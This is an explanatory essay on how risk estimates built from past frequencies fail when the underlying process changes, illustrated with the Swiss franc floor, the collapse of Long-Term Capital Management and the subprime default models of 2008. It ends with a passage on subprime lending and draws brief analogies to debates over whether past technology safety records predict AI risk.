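# When past frequencies mislead: risk estimates under a changed process, and the case of AI

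## How past frequencies become risk estimates

A frequency-based estimate is a probability taken from how often an event happened in past cases. Insurers use such estimates to price fire cover, surgeons to quote the risk of an operation, and banks to work out how much they might lose on a bad day. The past cases, including those in which nothing went wrong, are the track record. Whatever produced them (people, machines, rules, natural forces) is the underlying process. The estimate holds for the future only while that process stays roughly the same.

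Much of the disagreement over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is about whether this condition holds. Earlier technologies caused accidents, some of them terrible, but none has ended civilisation, and AI systems have so far done limited harm. How much we can infer from that record about more capable systems depends on whether they belong to the same underlying process. Finance, engineering and insurance have faced the same difficulty in cases whose outcomes are now known.

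### From counts to probabilities

If an event occurred k times in n trials, the natural estimate of its probability is k/n. Chance alone scatters such estimates around the true probability p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a contrast agent, which makes organs show up on a scan. The agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. If that rate came from one sample of 10,000, the estimate would be 0.15%, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points.

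The formula fails when k is zero, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero, as if the event were impossible. Fifty operations without a death, for example, do not show that a surgeon's patients face no risk. The usual remedy is the "rule of three". If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, because for any larger p the chance of n trials without the event would be less than 5%. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of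 keyhole operations without a death.

Now suppose that radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients. Lowering the bound to the old agent's 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

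The bound is an upper limit, so it is a poor best guess, but drug regulators use it almost as one. When a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale, the regulators' guidance is for companies to classify its frequency using 3/n from the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can give a rare reaction a higher frequency than it really has.

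A best guess needs a prior, meaning a view of p from before the trials. Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession treats every value of p as equally likely and gives 1/(n+2) after n clean trials, or 0.6% for the new agent. Winkler and colleagues object that this prior puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. They start instead from the old agent's 0.15%, add a judgement that the new agent's risk is 95% likely to be below 0.75%, and arrive at 0.022% for the next patient, with an upper limit of 0.11%. This steep drop from 0.15%, on such weak evidence, comes mostly from the shape of their prior, which concentrates its weight very close to zero. That prior rests on the belief that the new agent resembles the old.

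### What the count takes for granted

All this arithmetic assumes that the cases are alike, that they do not influence one another, and that the probability stays constant over time (stationarity). It also assumes that future cases will come from the same process as past ones.

Suppose a factory tests 300 parachutes and every one opens. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The factory then switches to a cheaper cord. The bound still applies to parachutes with the old cord, but people will now jump with the new ones, which have not been tested. Some of the old evidence may well carry over, since the canopy and stitching are the same. Deciding how much requires a judgement about what the cord does, and more tests of the old cord can't settle that.

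### Value at risk

Banks use the same reasoning in reverse, fixing a frequency and looking up the loss that goes with it. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) traces its rise to the stock market crash of October 1987 and to Dennis Weatherstone, chairman of JP Morgan. By 1989 Weatherstone was asking for a daily "4:15 Report" on how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly. Within a decade regulators were letting banks use their own VaR models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses.

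The simplest method is historical simulation. An analyst takes today's portfolio, worth €1 million in this example, and the price changes of the last 1,000 trading days, about four years. She calculates what the portfolio would have gained or lost on each of those days and sorts the results from worst to best. If the ten largest losses, in thousands of euros, are 61, 48, 44, 39, 37, 35, 33, 32, 31 and 30, the 1% VaR is the tenth loss, €30,000, because ten days are 1% of 1,000.

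If the worst day's loss had been €600,000 instead of €61,000, the VaR would still be €30,000, because it depends only on the tenth-largest loss. Expected shortfall, a companion measure, is the average of the ten largest losses, so it would rise from €39,000 to about €93,000. Neither measure can account for a kind of day that did not occur in those four years.

### Few cases, wrong tails, changed processes

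A frequency-based estimate can be wrong because there were too few cases, because the analyst assumed the wrong probability distribution for rare, large losses, or because the underlying process changed. People often confuse these errors, although each needs a different correction.

In the case of the 167 patients, the process is steady but there are too few cases. The rule of three gives a fair measure of the uncertainty, and more patients will reduce it.

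Estimating the chance of a loss larger than any in the data requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Many models assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which they become rarer very quickly. The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average, and under a normal distribution a daily loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. Simons (1997), in *Model Error*, cites a study that found fat tails in all 33 series of prices and exchange rates it examined, covering 1986 to 1996. The exchange rate between the dollar and the Mexican peso moved by more than five standard deviations on 20 occasions. Anyone who used a normal distribution for the peso therefore underestimated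 tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, even with plenty of data.

A regime change is a shift in the underlying process that alters the probabilities, and a regime is the period between such shifts. Statisticians call the resulting change in the data a structural break. After a regime change, adding more data from the old regime does harm because it narrows the uncertainty range around an estimate that no longer applies.

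A fat tail can be hard to tell from a regime change. Simons considers a bank that holds $10 million in pesos on 19 December 1994. The daily standard deviation over the previous year was 0.47%. Multiplying the position by that figure, by √10 (for ten trading days) and by 2.33 (for the 1% point of the normal curve) gives a two-week VaR of $347,000. Eight days later the dollar had risen from 3.47 pesos to 5, which would have cost the bank about $3 million. (Simons's own figure of $6.5 million does not fit those exchange rates.) Simons treats the episode as a lesson in fat tails, but a regime change describes it at least as well, because Mexico's government devalued the peso on 20 December and let it float two days later.

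### The 25-standard-deviation remark

In August 2007, early in the financial crisis, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that his firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if they followed a normal curve. A loss of seven standard deviations would be expected on one day in about three billion years. A loss of 25 standard deviations would be expected on one day in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, and the chance of one on any given day is about the same as the chance of winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

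A wrong model is a far better explanation for such a loss than bad luck, though bad luck is always possible. Haldane likewise concluded that "the model was wrong". Suppose an observer initially gives Goldman's model only one chance in a million of being wrong, and that, if it is wrong, the true probability of such a loss is one in a trillion per day. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how probable it made the loss, and the odds that the model is wrong come out above 10¹¹⁹ to 1. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes the same argument about an earlier fund's "10 sigma" loss, and asks whether one is using the ruler to measure the table or the table to measure the ruler.

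Real losses may have fat tails, which would make a loss of 25 standard deviations far less improbable than calculated. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this too quickly, arguing in a footnote that moving the decimal point by a hundred places makes no practical difference. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails, such a loss comes about once in 300 years, and a large bank might fairly call that bad luck. Two on consecutive days, if the days are independent, come about once in 20 million years. So a fat tail could account for one such day, but a run of them means that the days were not independent or that the probabilities had shifted. Viniar's remark is good evidence that the model had failed, but it gives little indication of which assumption was at fault.

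### The Swiss franc in 2015

Nobody disputes that the process changed in the case of the Swiss franc, or when it changed. During 2011, investors fleeing the euro zone's debt crisis drove the franc up steeply. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, capped the franc's value by setting a minimum exchange rate of 1.20 francs per euro, and said it would buy unlimited foreign currency to enforce it, according to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011).

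The floor held for more than three years. The bank's purchases absorbed the pressure and daily price changes shrank; on every trading day from 8 to 14 January 2015 the official daily rate was 1.201 francs. But the bank's chairman later told shareholders that the floor could be held only by interventions "of rapidly increasing magnitude" (Jordan (2015), in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*). On 12 January the bank's vice-chairman was still calling the floor the cornerstone of its policy, but the bank abandoned it at 10:30 a.m. on 15 January.

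Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017) found in *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* that the franc rose by nearly 41% against the euro in twenty minutes and then settled about 14% up. The European Central Bank's daily rate put the euro at 1.028 francs, which Danielsson (2015) gives as a 16% rise in the franc in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*. Danielsson applied six standard methods of estimating risk to the previous 1,000 days of that series. Three feed an estimate of recent volatility into a normal curve. In GARCH, a common model, volatility jumps after large moves and fades in calm periods. Extreme value theory fits a separate, fat tail to the largest moves. The figures below come from the article's data page and are for a €1,000 position, which actually lost about €144.

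| Method | 1% VaR for 15 January | Implied frequency of such a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.04 | none can be calculated |
| Moving average, normal curve | €11.42 | once in about 10²¹⁷ years |
| Weighted moving average, normal curve | €1.59 | too rare to compute |
| GARCH, normal curve | €1.71 | too rare to compute |
| GARCH, fat-tailed curve | €2.10 | once in 14 million years |
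| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | once in 109 years |

A 1% VaR is not a cap on losses, so the breach alone proves little. The last column is stronger evidence against the models. Even with fat tails, the GARCH model puts such a fall at once in millions of years. Extreme value theory does best, but its estimate is sensitive to the window. With 500 days, all of them under the floor, it gives once in about 4,900 years. The same shorter window halves the historical-simulation VaR, to €6.82, because the longer one included the volatile trading of 2011, before the floor existed. More days under the floor would have made the estimates worse.

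The fat-tailed GARCH model then went from underestimating the risk to overestimating it. Two business days after the jump, its forecast was €218, a hundred times its earlier level. But the jump had closed the gap between the floor and the price the market would otherwise have set, so, as Danielsson points out, that gap could not cause another jump.

Traders who looked beyond past prices did somewhat better, because they knew that a policy was holding the price and that policies end. An option to sell euros below 1.20 francs is worth nothing if the floor is sure to hold, so traders pay more for it the more they doubt the floor. Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, inferred from such prices that in the final months traders gave the floor only about an 80% chance of lasting another three months. Funke, Loermann and Moessner (2017), in *The discontinuation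 of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015*, estimated a higher risk, a 45% to 50% chance that the rate would be below the floor when the options expired. Their estimate is probably too high, since they fitted smooth curves to the option prices, and a smooth curve centred near 1.20 has almost half its area below 1.20 whatever traders believe. Even Jermann's estimate, a one in five chance that the floor would end within three months, is far higher than once in 14 million years.

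The argument about AI has the same form. Past technologies arguably had something like the franc's floor, which limited the harm they could do, because they needed people to operate them and people could usually stop them and repair the damage. If AI systems that plan and act for themselves remove that limit, the earlier record is about as poor a guide to their risks as the franc's stability at 1.20 was to its risks after the floor was removed. If AI is instead one more technology, under the same laws and built and run by the same kinds of engineers, the record is good evidence. Currency traders knew that the floor existed and learned within minutes that it had gone. With AI, people dispute both whether past technologies had such a limit and whether AI removes it.

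## Short samples and crowded trades: market-risk models in 1998 and 2007

In the summer of 1998, several bond and share markets changed because of what the traders in them were doing. Nobody announced this change, whereas the Swiss National Bank ended the franc's old regime itself, at a known minute. The change ruined Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut, that invested mostly for banks and other financial institutions. John Meriwether, a well-known bond trader, ran it with partners who included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on option prices. They knew the standard methods of measuring risk, including value at risk (VaR), as well as anyone.

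### The trades

LTCM's basic trade used two nearly identical assets with different prices. The fund bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. If the whole market rose or fell, the gain on one asset would roughly cancel the loss on the other, so the fund made or lost money only when the gap between the two prices changed.

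MacKenzie (2006), in *Arbitrage*, gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, which split the income of a single oil group 60:40. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that split justified. LTCM bought Shell, sold Royal Dutch short and waited for a change in British tax law to narrow the gap.

Swaps played a larger part. In a swap, two parties exchange fixed-rate for floating-rate interest on the same notional sum. The swap spread is the difference between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond of similar length. By 1998 LTCM had bet heavily that this spread would narrow in the United States and Britain.

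Such price gaps are small, so the fund had to borrow to make them worth pursuing. In one swap trade it took a $5 billion position with $100 million to $125 million of its own capital and made $35 million within eight months. The gain was 0.7% of the position but at least 28% of the capital. After fees, investors earned 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996. When the return dropped to 17% in 1997, LTCM handed back about 36% of its $7.4 billion capital and borrowed more to keep its trades going (Stulz 2008, *Risk Management Failures*). Early in 1998 its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, was about 27 to 1.

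The fund also sold five-year options on share indices, which are worth more when shares are more volatile. In 1997 their prices implied a volatility of 20% a year or higher, while the volatility of the main American index had been only 10% to 13% for several years. LTCM was in effect selling insurance at a premium well above the recent rate of claims, and it would profit as long as volatility stayed near its recent level.

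### The fund's own estimate of its risk

According to Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, LTCM told its investors to expect its results to have a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of about $5 billion. Under a normal distribution, this implied a 1% VaR of $105 million for a day and $480 million for a month.

The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by √21, for the 21 trading days in a month. This assumes that one day's result doesn't affect the next. If losses on Monday force sales that cause more losses on Tuesday, a bad month can be far worse than the formula implies.

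Within these assumptions the partners were cautious. MacKenzie, who interviewed several of them, reports that the American swap spread had varied with a standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and that they used 15 in their model. They also tested higher correlations than they had observed. Correlation measures how closely two positions move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect step. In five years of data the correlations between LTCM's positions were typically 0.1 or lower, and the fund ran analyses at about 0.3. The model put the fund's volatility at 14.5% a year, higher than the 11% in its track record.

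In a large portfolio, the correlations matter more than the risk of any one position. If n positions each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the portfolio's standard deviation is σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ). LTCM had thirteen major positions. For thirteen equally risky positions, the formula gives 5.3σ when the correlation is 0.1, 7.7σ when it is 0.3, and 13σ when it is 1 and they all move together. The partners had reason to expect low correlations, since little in the wider economy connected the price of Shell shares with Italian government bonds or American mortgages.

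### August and September 1998

The trouble began at Salomon Brothers, the investment bank where Meriwether and several of his partners had once worked. In early July, Salomon's owner, the financial group Travelers, closed the bank's American arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. Salomon then quickly sold the desk's positions. Many were the same as LTCM's, so the sales moved prices against LTCM as well.

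On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued the currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but other investors had a good deal, and they covered their losses by selling other assets. Many also moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, the kind that LTCM had typically sold short. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and 44% of its capital over the month.

On 2 September Meriwether sent investors a fax that reported the loss and invited them to put in more money. The invitation made sense, because a fund that could wait stood to profit more from the wider price gaps. But within minutes the fax was on the internet, and traders began to sell anything they thought LTCM owned. Hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of storm damage, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely. Banks that had bought options from LTCM could demand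 more collateral as those options rose in value. Because the options hardly traded, a wide range of values was plausible, and the banks chose high ones. This cost LTCM about $1 billion in September.

By the end of that month the fund had lost more than $4 billion, or 92% of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden bankruptcy would freeze several markets, so it called LTCM's largest trading partners together. Fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

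The table sets the losses that Rahl lists against LTCM's own standard deviations, with the frequency that a normal curve implies for each.

| Period in 1998 | Loss | Standard deviations | Implied frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $310 million | 1.5 | once in 15 months |
| June | $450 million | 2.2 | once in 6 years |
| August | $1,700 million | 8.3 | once in over 1,000 trillion years |
| 21 August | $550 million | 12.2 | once in about 10³¹ years |
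| 21 September | $550 million | 12.2 | once in about 10³¹ years |

(Rahl gives 80 trillion years for August, which is about right for a daily loss of 8.3 standard deviations but not for a monthly one.)

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the report of the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, treated excessive leverage as the main policy issue. Leverage explains why a given price change hurt Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) so much, but not why prices moved so far. LTCM's leverage ratio of 27 to 1 was also the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of 1998.

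### The short history

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. Rahl, drawing on Jorion, says that many of LTCM's models went back only three years, and that other samples from the previous two decades would have given a daily standard deviation of $200 million. With that figure, a one-day loss of $550 million is 2.75 standard deviations, which a normal curve produces about once in 16 months, and the total loss for August is an unremarkable 1.9 standard deviations.

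But a daily standard deviation of $200 million comes to about $3.2 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the fund's capital, and until 1998 LTCM's actual volatility was about a sixth of that. A partner who had insisted on the higher figure would have looked wrong for four years. Under that figure, LTCM would have had to cut its positions by more than three-quarters to keep to its stated level of risk. Choosing between the two samples meant judging whether the same process had produced both the turbulence of earlier years and the calm of the 1990s.

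Jorion also found that a fund will tend to understate its risk if it uses the same estimates to choose positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a hundred possible trades all have a true standard deviation of 10, but estimates from a short sample range from 7 to 13. A fund seeking the highest return per unit of estimated risk will mostly choose trades with estimates near 7. If it then measures its portfolio's risk with the same estimates, it will report much less risk than it has. The method also favours trades whose risks have not shown up recently, such as selling options.

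A longer history would have reduced this bias, because estimates from more data vary less. But for some of LTCM's trades, a longer history did not exist. Swaps had existed only since the early 1980s, and several European trades depended on the arrival of a single currency, which had no precedent among economies of that size.

### The imitators

MacKenzie puts more weight on LTCM's imitators. The fund's profits were famous, and traders at other firms heard the complaint "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. No other firm held the whole portfolio, but together the imitators held much of it, in what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio". At first this probably helped LTCM, because the imitators' purchases closed the price gaps sooner.

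In August the same overlap hurt LTCM. Some holders had to sell, which widened the gaps and caused losses that made other holders sell too. Managers at a large British bank with no tradition of such trading abandoned a bet on British swap spreads when they saw the losses, although the trade would probably have made money if held to the end. The correlations between LTCM's positions rose to about 0.7. Shell shares and Italian bonds were connected because the same firms owned both and were selling both.

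The usual explanation of the crisis is a "flight to quality", in which frightened investors everywhere preferred safe assets. This explanation and MacKenzie's predict the same losses for most of LTCM's positions, so he looked for places where their predictions differ. A flight to quality should have widened swap spreads in every country. Forced sales of the superportfolio should have widened them most where LTCM and its imitators had bet on narrowing, and held them down where they had bet on widening. These are the averages he found, in basis points.

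| Country | LTCM's position | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | bet on narrowing | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | bet on narrowing | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | bet on widening | 17 | 23 | 6 |

Share options followed the same pattern. LTCM had sold options on American, British, French, German and Swiss indices, and the volatility implied by their prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points. The rise was 4.7 points for the main Japanese index, on which LTCM had not sold options.

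This is good evidence for crowding, but it has limits. The prices came from LTCM's successor fund, and the partners MacKenzie interviewed had reason to favour an account in which other people's selling ruined them. The comparison also covers only four countries. The French spread started from a lower level, so the contrast with the United States is smaller in percentage terms (a rise of 35% against 56%) than in basis points.

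After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investors again rushed into safe assets. LTCM's successor held broadly similar positions on a smaller scale, and its return that month was about zero. MacKenzie's interviewees thought the total capital in such trades was then perhaps a tenth of what it had been in 1998.

The rise in correlations cannot explain the losses by itself. In the example of thirteen equal positions, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the portfolio's standard deviation by 43%. The loss of 21 August would then be 8.5 standard deviations instead of 12.2. Individual positions must also have moved much further than their histories suggested. The average American swap spread rose by 23 basis points in just over two months, while LTCM's model used a standard deviation of 15 basis points for a full year.

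Jorion and MacKenzie may both be right, but their explanations imply different remedies. A longer sample would have helped if the original was too short, but if the danger came from the number of firms with the same trades, LTCM needed to know what other firms held, which it could not have learned from any length of price history. Meriwether concluded that the "nature of the world had changed" without the partners recognising it.

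### Endogenous risk

Endogenous risk is created by the actions of those who measure and manage it. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare it to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. Most risk models treat markets like roulette, where past spins are a sound guide to the odds because no bet affects the wheel.

Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed badly under its first crowds when it opened on 10 June 2000 and was then closed for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. If a thousand people walk at random, these pushes nearly cancel out, and the chance that everyone will fall into step seems negligible. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their balance at the same moment, which moves the bridge further and makes them adjust again. If there are enough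 people on the bridge, they are almost certain to end up walking in step.

In later tests, the bridge's sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on it, then rose sharply when ten more joined. An engineer could have run a hundred trials with 150 people without seeing a large sway, and still had little idea how much the bridge would sway with 170.

Markets have a similar feedback loop. When prices fall, lenders ask funds that have borrowed money for more collateral (a margin call). The funds sell assets to raise it, which pushes prices down further. A shared risk model can add to the selling, because higher volatility raises every bank's VaR at once and each bank cuts its positions to get back under its limit. Danielsson and Shin accept that the roulette view works well enough while traders hold varied positions. It fails when many of them hold the same ones, and a long calm makes that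 more likely because it encourages traders to borrow more and join whatever trade has been profitable.

They found similar signs in the currency market in October 1998. Many investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened, these investors rushed to buy yen to repay their loans. In one week the dollar fell by about 15% against the yen but by less than 2% against the German mark. A general loss of confidence in the dollar should have made it fall sharply against both currencies.

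Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) state the idea mathematically in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. Traders' actions depend on the risk they perceive, and actual risk depends on their actions, so actual risk is a function f of perceived risk. The market is in equilibrium when the two are equal, at a "fixed point" r where f(r) = r. Past prices reflect what traders believed at the time. If a new risk estimate changes those beliefs, traders will change their positions, and risk will move away from the level past prices showed.

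Writing four years after the 1998 collapse, Danielsson and Shin say that such a collapse is a near certainty under the right conditions. Those conditions are much harder to recognise beforehand. The US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that regulators looked at individual firms and markets and failed to address the links between industries. The theory can explain why an estimate from past prices failed, but producing a better estimate would require figures on how crowded a trade is.

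### Did bank capital rules cause the selling?

One version of this account is specific enough to test. Rules that took effect at the end of 1997 let commercial banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to set their trading capital. Critics argued that Russia's default raised volatility and therefore the banks' VaR, so the banks needed more capital or smaller positions. According to the critics, the banks sold, which raised volatility again.

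*Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (Jorion, 2002) examined how required capital behaved in practice. The rule set it at the larger of yesterday's VaR and a multiple, at least three, of the average VaR over the last 60 trading days. Suppose VaR has been steady at V₀ and then jumps to V. With the minimum multiple, yesterday's VaR becomes the larger number only if V > 3(V + 59V₀)/60, or about V > 3.1V₀. Banks had to use at least a year of data, so one day could hardly move VaR that far. With a simple one-year average, it would take a price change of 46.5 standard deviations. For a fixed holding of American shares, the requirement under the most reactive method peaked only at the end of November 1998, when the crisis was over.

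That defence of the capital rule is convincing, but Jorion's evidence against crowding is weaker. He cites a finding that the daily trading results of six large American banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000, too low for banks with nearly identical positions. But a 27-month average can be low even if correlations were high during two months of crisis, and the correlations between LTCM's own positions had been about that low until August 1998.

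Much of the selling that MacKenzie's interviewees describe had other causes, including margin calls, nervous managers, investors who wanted their money back, and internal limits that forced trading desks to sell immediately. Jorion partly answers the point about internal limits. The rules also required commercial banks to use the same slow-moving VaR for their own decisions, but investment banks and hedge funds were free to use faster-moving measures.

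A similar dispute surrounds the crash of October 1987. Many American funds at the time used "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling shares as prices fell. Danielsson and Shin note that under such formulas funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares in the three trading days before the crash, but they managed to sell only $4 billion, and the backlog reached the market on Monday morning. Jorion cites a comparison of 23 countries in which prices fell less on average in the five with portfolio insurance than in the other 18. This does not rule out portfolio insurance as a cause, because selling in New York could have lowered prices everywhere.

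### Bad luck or a bad estimate?

Stulz warns that a large loss does not by itself show that risk management failed. He imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 24.05%, which makes the fund an excellent bet. If the loss comes, managers who knew the odds did not mismeasure the risk. If the chance of the loss had really been 25%, the expected return would have been 1.25%, less than investors could have earned on safe Treasury bills, and the managers would have made a grave mistake. Stulz argues that outsiders who see one such loss cannot tell from it which of the two funds they were watching.

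The loss is evidence for the second set of odds, under which it is 25 times as probable as under the first. The four good years favour the first set, but the five-year record as a whole is still about eight times as probable under the second. Someone with strong independent grounds for the 1% figure could reasonably keep believing it, but should be less confident than before.

Stulz's defence covers one of LTCM's claims reasonably well. The fund had told investors to expect a loss of more than 20% in about one year in fifty, which implies roughly a 10% chance of such a loss within its first five years. The defence fails for the far more precise figure of $45 million a day, because two losses of twelve standard deviations within a month cannot be put down to bad luck. The partners did not rely on that figure alone, since they also worked out how events such as a stock-market crash or an Italian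 default would affect the fund. But the figure was wrong, and they had included it in the information they gave investors.

### What a longer record showed in 2007

Rahl reports that LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld conceded in 2009 that the fund would have collapsed far more spectacularly in 2007–2008 had it survived until then. By that time, banks had fed their models data from the years between the two crises, a period Haldane calls the "Golden Decade". He compared 1998–2007 with British economic records that begin in 1857. The figures below are standard deviations, in percentage points.

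| Annual UK figure | 1998–2007 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Growth of earnings | 0.5 | 6.4 |

Haldane puts the long-run variability at 4, 5, 7 and 12 times that of the Golden Decade. The difference affected what banks prepared for, because British regulators required them to simulate a once-in-25-years downturn. In 2007 the worst fall in output of the previous 25 years was 1.4%, whereas the average such fall over the full record was 3.8%. In 2009 British output fell by more than 4%.

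For shares, the monthly standard deviation was 4.1% both in the Golden Decade and in a record that goes back to 1693, so a VaR calculated from a normal curve would have been about the same with either sample. But the long record had much fatter tails. Under the Golden Decade's distribution, the falls of September and October 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, and of October 1987 would have been 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations. Haldane's measure of tail fatness is 16 times higher for the long record, but this somewhat overstates the extra danger to investors, because his figures also show that the long record's extremes are skewed towards large gains.

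He then worked out how this affected the price of insurance against a fall in shares. An insurer who relied on the Golden Decade in mid-2007 would have undercharged by about 45% for cover that began at the current price, and by nearly 90% for cover against only the part of a fall beyond 50%. Relying on the short sample therefore underpriced tail risk the most. Someone who sold five-year protection in June 2007 against a fall of more than 40% would have faced a loss of about 60 times the premium by February 2009, and roughly half of that loss came from underestimating the distribution.

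Haldane attributes part of the error to "disaster myopia", the tendency to treat a disaster as less likely the longer ago it happened, until people ignore it altogether. He observes that after a long calm this looks much like correct reasoning. Laplace's rule of succession also gives a lower probability after each quiet year, so a banker who has forgotten the last crisis and one who is updating properly on recent data may give the same estimate. Incentives also played a part. Before the crisis, a banker told Bank of England officials that nobody gained from modelling a severe shock, because if one came they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

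### "This time was different"

The older data were available in 2007, but there was an argument for leaving them out. Many people in finance believed that better risk management had created a new era of higher returns and lower risk, and that past booms and busts were therefore no longer a guide. Haldane sums up the belief as "this time was different". Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff titled their 2009 history of eight centuries of financial crises *This Time Is Different* because investors and governments had so often said something similar before a crash.

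LTCM's partners trusted recent data too much in 1998 and missed a change in the underlying process. The people who trusted recent data in 2007, however, did so because they thought the process had changed. Lending and trading had changed a great deal, but they were wrong to think that the changes had made the system safer. Their evidence for this was largely the calm of the previous decade, the same period that supplied the data in their models.

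Long records have faults too. A series that starts in 1857 includes two world wars and the gold standard, and some of its volatility may never return. Rahl calculated how fat the tails of an American share index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, were in each decade since the 1890s. On a scale where a normal curve scores 3, the index scored 4.6 in the 1970s and 70.9 in the 1980s, so the figure of 23 for the whole period describes neither decade. But because a long record mixes many regimes, it also shows how often quiet ones have ended, which a sample from within a single quiet regime cannot show.

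The claim that AI makes past safety records misleading resembles the bankers' claim of a new era, although it implies more danger rather than less. Under both claims, a long record should be discounted because the underlying process has changed. The bankers could have tested their claim against evidence other than the recent calm, such as how much firms had borrowed and how many of them held the same assets. The claim about AI likewise needs evidence about what the systems can do and who can stop them.

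## Changed lending: the default models behind the 2008 crisis

The 2007–2008 crisis began with losses on American home loans, especially subprime mortgages, which lenders make to people with a poor credit history. Banks, investors and rating agencies had judged these loans with statistical models fitted to the repayment of earlier ones, and the models predicted far too few defaults. Some economists think this happened because lenders had stopped choosing borrowers as carefully, so the old loans were a poor guide to the new ones. Others think the models were adequate, but the people using them were too sure that house prices would keep rising.

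### From credit score to default probability

A default model uses a few recorded facts about a loan to estimate the probability that the borrower will stop paying. One is the borrower's credit score. The usual American score, FICO, is nearly always between 500 and 800 and ranks people by their chance of missing a payment, or worse, within two years. It doesn't reflect income or savings. Another input is the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. Someone who borrows 95% of the value has put in little of their own money. Most models also use the interest rate, the type of loan, and whether the borrower has documented their income and assets.

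The standard method is logistic regression. The analyst multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A computer finds the weights that best fit the defaults among past loans. Suppose a borrower with a credit score of 620 has a z of −2.5, so the probability is 7.6%. If a score 70 points lower raises z to −2, the probability rises to 11.9%.

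This estimate is still based on frequencies, because the weights depend on how often similar people defaulted in the past. But the track record includes only people a lender had accepted, and lenders used to know more than they wrote down. A loan officer might find out that an applicant's job was at risk, or that the appraiser had overvalued the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, call such knowledge "soft information", because an outsider can't verify it. The score, the loan-to-value ratio and the documents are "hard information".

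### Why a lender checks

Checking borrowers costs money, and a lender gains from it mainly on the loans it keeps. In securitisation, a lender sells its loans, a bank pools thousands of them, and investors buy claims on the repayments. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

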